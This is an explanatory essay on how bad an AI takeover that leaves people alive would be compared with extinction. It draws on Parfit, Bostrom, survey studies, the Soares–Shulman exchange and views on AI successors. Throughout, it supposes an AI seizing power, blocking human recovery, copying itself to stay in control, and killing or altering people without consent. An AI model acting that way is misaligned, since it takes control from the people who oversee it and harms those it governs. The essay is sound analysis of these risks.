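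The argument depends on the future being long. *Summary: High risk, low reward* describes a model in which humanity runs some risk of extinction in every century. In that model, removing this century's risk adds only one century to humanity's expected survival, whether the risk is 20% a century (an increase from four centuries to five) or 1% (from 99 to 100). Parfit's billion years would be realistic only if the risk eventually fell to almost nothing.

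Some philosophers reject Parfit's conclusion for other reasons. Torres (2025) distinguishes equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. On an equivalence view, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, including the deaths and suffering involved. On a further-loss view, such as Parfit's, the loss of humanity's future makes extinction worse. A pro-extinctionist thinks a world without people would be better, but can still object to killing them.

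### Whether most people agree with Parfit

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked British laypeople to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Among participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23% thought the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

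Other participants saw changed versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, they told participants that any survivors would recover and have a very long future, better than today in every way. The researchers then repeated the experiment in the United States.

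| Version | British participants who agreed with Parfit | American participants who agreed with Parfit |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend to overlook the long term. The last two versions more or less told participants what to think about, so the results show that people's judgements can change, but not which judgement is right. Of 28 people committed to reducing existential risk who saw the plain version, 86% agreed with Parfit.

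In newer surveys, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 66–70% of American and Chinese participants thought extinction within 100 years would be bad, and 7–9% thought it would be good. The most common reasons for calling it bad included the loss of all human progress and a duty to future generations, so people do think of the long term when asked for reasons. But Americans ranked preventing extinction below improving healthcare, education, and law and order.

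None of the versions that Schubert and colleagues used described survivors living under someone else's permanent control, so the experiments don't show how people would compare that outcome with extinction.

### Why a takeover changes the comparison

Parfit's reasoning depends on survivors being able to rebuild. Bostrom expects that they eventually would, even if a nuclear war destroyed civilisation, and says that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery wouldn't happen. After a takeover, the AI itself could prevent recovery, because it would have a reason to stop people from building a rival. Unlike a human dictator, who eventually dies, it could stay in power by copying itself.

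The human population might therefore return to eight billion without regaining any influence over the future. How much humanity would have lost depends on whether it would otherwise have spread into space. Bostrom estimates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10¹⁶ lives of ordinary length, while a civilisation that spread through the universe and ran minds on computers could support at least 10⁵². If an AI left a billion people on Earth for that long and took everything else, humanity would keep all the lives in the smaller estimate but only one part in 10³⁶ of the larger one.

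| Outcome | Deaths among people now alive | Future lost on Earth | Future lost in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| War kills 99%, and survivors rebuild | 8.1 billion | Very little | Very little |
| AI takes over without killing anyone and leaves people Earth | None | None | Nearly all |
| AI kills 99% and leaves the survivors Earth | 8.1 billion | Very little | Nearly all |
| AI kills everyone | 8.2 billion | All | All |

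The table assumes that people on Earth would live as well under the AI as they would have without it. If so, someone who thinks mainly about Earth can still agree with Parfit after a takeover, because even a few survivors could have an enormous number of descendants. But someone who counts the whole reachable universe will think the greatest difference is between keeping power and losing it, because the 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, though worth the same either way, are worth very little compared with what the AI took.

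Survivors also keep some chance of regaining control, which extinction rules out. A 1% chance in each century would give them a 63% chance of succeeding within 10,000 years. An AI with overwhelming power could keep the chance far lower. But an AI with a limited goal might stop exercising control, and Bales suggests that people's disempowerment could then be temporary.

### Existential catastrophe without extinction

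Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. People can survive the second kind. For example, a stable world government might stop them from ever reaching advanced technology, which Bostrom includes under "permanent stagnation". Or civilisation might reach advanced technology in a dismally and permanently flawed way, which he calls "flawed realization".

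By "humanity", Bostrom means all intelligent life that began on Earth, including any that isn't biologically human. An AI that killed everyone and filled space with paperclips might therefore count as a flawed realization rather than extinction, since an intelligence from Earth would survive. Bostrom doesn't think it would necessarily be a catastrophe if people changed themselves into something other than *Homo sapiens*, but he thinks permanently preventing all such change might be one. By that standard, an AI that kept everyone healthy and comfortable but never let them develop further could still have caused an existential catastrophe.

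Bales mostly leaves open the separate question of whether losing power is bad in itself. He notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from the loss of democratic control. Having power over someone also doesn't always disempower them. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and for their benefit. An AI that took power without consent would be harder to defend this way, even if it governed well.

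Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, count threats to human autonomy as catastrophic risks, alongside threats to human existence. By contrast, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Nyholm (2022), who challenged the usual assumption that having control over AI is good and losing it is bad.

Some writers treat extinction as one form of disempowerment, including Dung, who argues in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. *Existential risk is badly named* separates extinction from outcomes in which people survive but humanity loses its potential, because most ethical views would make preventing extinction a priority. Someone who gives no weight to the distant future still has a strong reason to prevent everyone's death, but much less reason to mind if humanity never leaves the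 solar system.

### The lost universe and the people alive now

In the 2023 comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares wrote that he hadn't thought much about whether people would end up dead, in an alien zoo or on an asteroid. He is mostly concerned with making the future of the universe wonderful, and humanity would lose nearly all of that future in each of these cases.

Shulman replied that most people care much more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that everyone will almost certainly die would therefore mislead them if the speaker actually expects humanity to keep a small share of the universe. He compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.

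Soares answered that he does expect people to die. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thinks that outcome unlikely. Shulman pointed out that people with a small share of resources wouldn't have to be confined or live primitively, because an AI could avoid both while giving up little. Soares also doubts that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. He guesses that those who say they do would change their minds if they reflected.

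These views can favour different policies. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover, which would kill half of humanity on average. One policy would reduce the chance of takeover to 19%. Another would leave it at 20% but reduce the average death toll to 40% of humanity.

| | Expected deaths prevented | Added chance that humanity keeps control of its future |
|---|---|---|
| Make takeover less likely | 41 million | 1 percentage point |
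| Make takeover less deadly | 164 million | None |

Someone who cares mainly about people alive today should choose to make a takeover less deadly, while someone who shares Soares's priorities should choose to make it less likely.

Christiano wants humanity to build an excellent civilisation. He also considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, so the exact figure has little effect on how much he worries about AI.

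People who hold these two views can also disagree about how soon to build advanced AI. Someone who prioritizes people alive today might accept some risk of takeover if AI could greatly extend their lives, since many of them would die during a long delay. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov questions whether people who argue this way are serious, because few of them choose cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. But someone may reject cryonics because they don't expect it to work.

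### A successor civilisation of AIs

Some people think that human extinction would be less bad if AIs built a worthwhile civilisation of their own. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone. Humans had many predecessors, he said, and it is arrogant to think that the human form should last forever. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly expected different kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win. When Elon Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist".

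In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares quote both men and say that they themselves care about minds of every kind, including ones that run on computers and share no human values. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, but they think an AI built in a hurry would probably kill everyone and leave nothing valuable in their place.

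One of their reasons is that a superintelligence might not be conscious, in which case its civilisation could contain nobody who enjoyed anything. Even a conscious AI might not want to create other flourishing minds. They argue that most possible minds don't value diversity, so a single AI with all the power would probably prevent other civilisations from developing within its reach.

They illustrate this with a story in which an AI fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The puppets are vaguely human in shape, and no two ever say the same thing. The result is extremely complex, but neither the puppets nor the AI can feel anything, so nobody is there to appreciate it.

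*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful about AIs that have the right goals. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to let well-aligned AIs make decisions could be a grave mistake. This is an argument for choosing to give some control to AIs that share people's aims, so it offers little reassurance about an AI that takes power because its aims are different.

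A good AI successor would make humanity's loss of the universe less serious, but any deaths it caused would be just as bad. If an AI civilisation were half as valuable as the one humanity could have built, a takeover would destroy half of the future's value instead of nearly all of it, whether or not people survived. Killing people would also be a reason to doubt that the successor was good, since it could probably have spared everyone while giving up very little.

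### What counts as survival

People disagree about whether some possible outcomes count as survival. The answer can differ for the people now alive and for humanity as a whole.

| What the AI does | People now alive | Humanity's long future |
|---|---|---|
| Stores brain scans without running them | Dead, unless running a scan later would bring the person back | Lost unless someone runs the scans |
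| Runs people as uploads | Alive only if an upload is the same person | Continues within the AI's limits |
| Alters people without their consent | Depends on how much of each person is left | Continues, perhaps in a form people would have rejected |
| Kills everyone and recreates humanity from records | Dead | Resumes within the AI's limits |
| Ruins the biosphere but keeps people in shelters | Alive | Continues within the AI's limits |

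**Scans and uploads.** A stored scan has no experiences, so a person whose scan is never run is no better off than someone who died. If the scan is run, how that person fares depends largely on whether the upload is the same person or only a copy. Commenters on Nesov's post disagree about a similar question in cryonics. One view is that a person isn't truly dead as long as future technology could reconstruct their mind from the remains of their brain. Another commenter cares about the continuation of his own first-person experience, and regards a copy with his memories as something like a twin brother who branched off unusually late.

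On the first view, a scanned person could survive by being revived later, so an AI that stores scans of everyone has kept open the possibility of saving them. On the second view, the scans are only records of people the AI has killed. Greenblatt's answer depends on whether the person would accept being uploaded. Whether the same people survive matters less for Bostrom's purposes, because he counts minds on computers as part of humanity's future.

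**Alteration.** Everyone changes over a lifetime, so there is no exact point at which an altered person becomes someone else. If an AI replaced 1% of a person's remaining original memories and values each year, about half would be left after 70 years, although no single year's change would look like death. Soares would not count an optimised imitation of humanity as survival. Bostrom welcomes some radical changes to human nature, but he means changes that people might have reason to want. A change that would be progress if people chose it could therefore be a catastrophe if an AI forced it on them.

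**Recreation.** If an AI killed everyone and later made new people from records, this would not help those it had killed, and their deaths would be as bad as in any other extinction. Someone who values the continuation of humanity might see the gap as an interruption if the AI did bring humans back. They would have to be sure that it would, because until then the outcome would be the same as permanent extinction.

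Humanity would not be extinct if even a few thousand people survived in sealed shelters after the biosphere was destroyed. But the survivors might depend on the AI for air and food, which would make it almost impossible to resist or leave. Someone who cares only about people might judge this outcome mainly by how many died and how well the survivors lived. The loss of the biosphere would be a further great loss to anyone who also values other species, even if every person reached a shelter in time.
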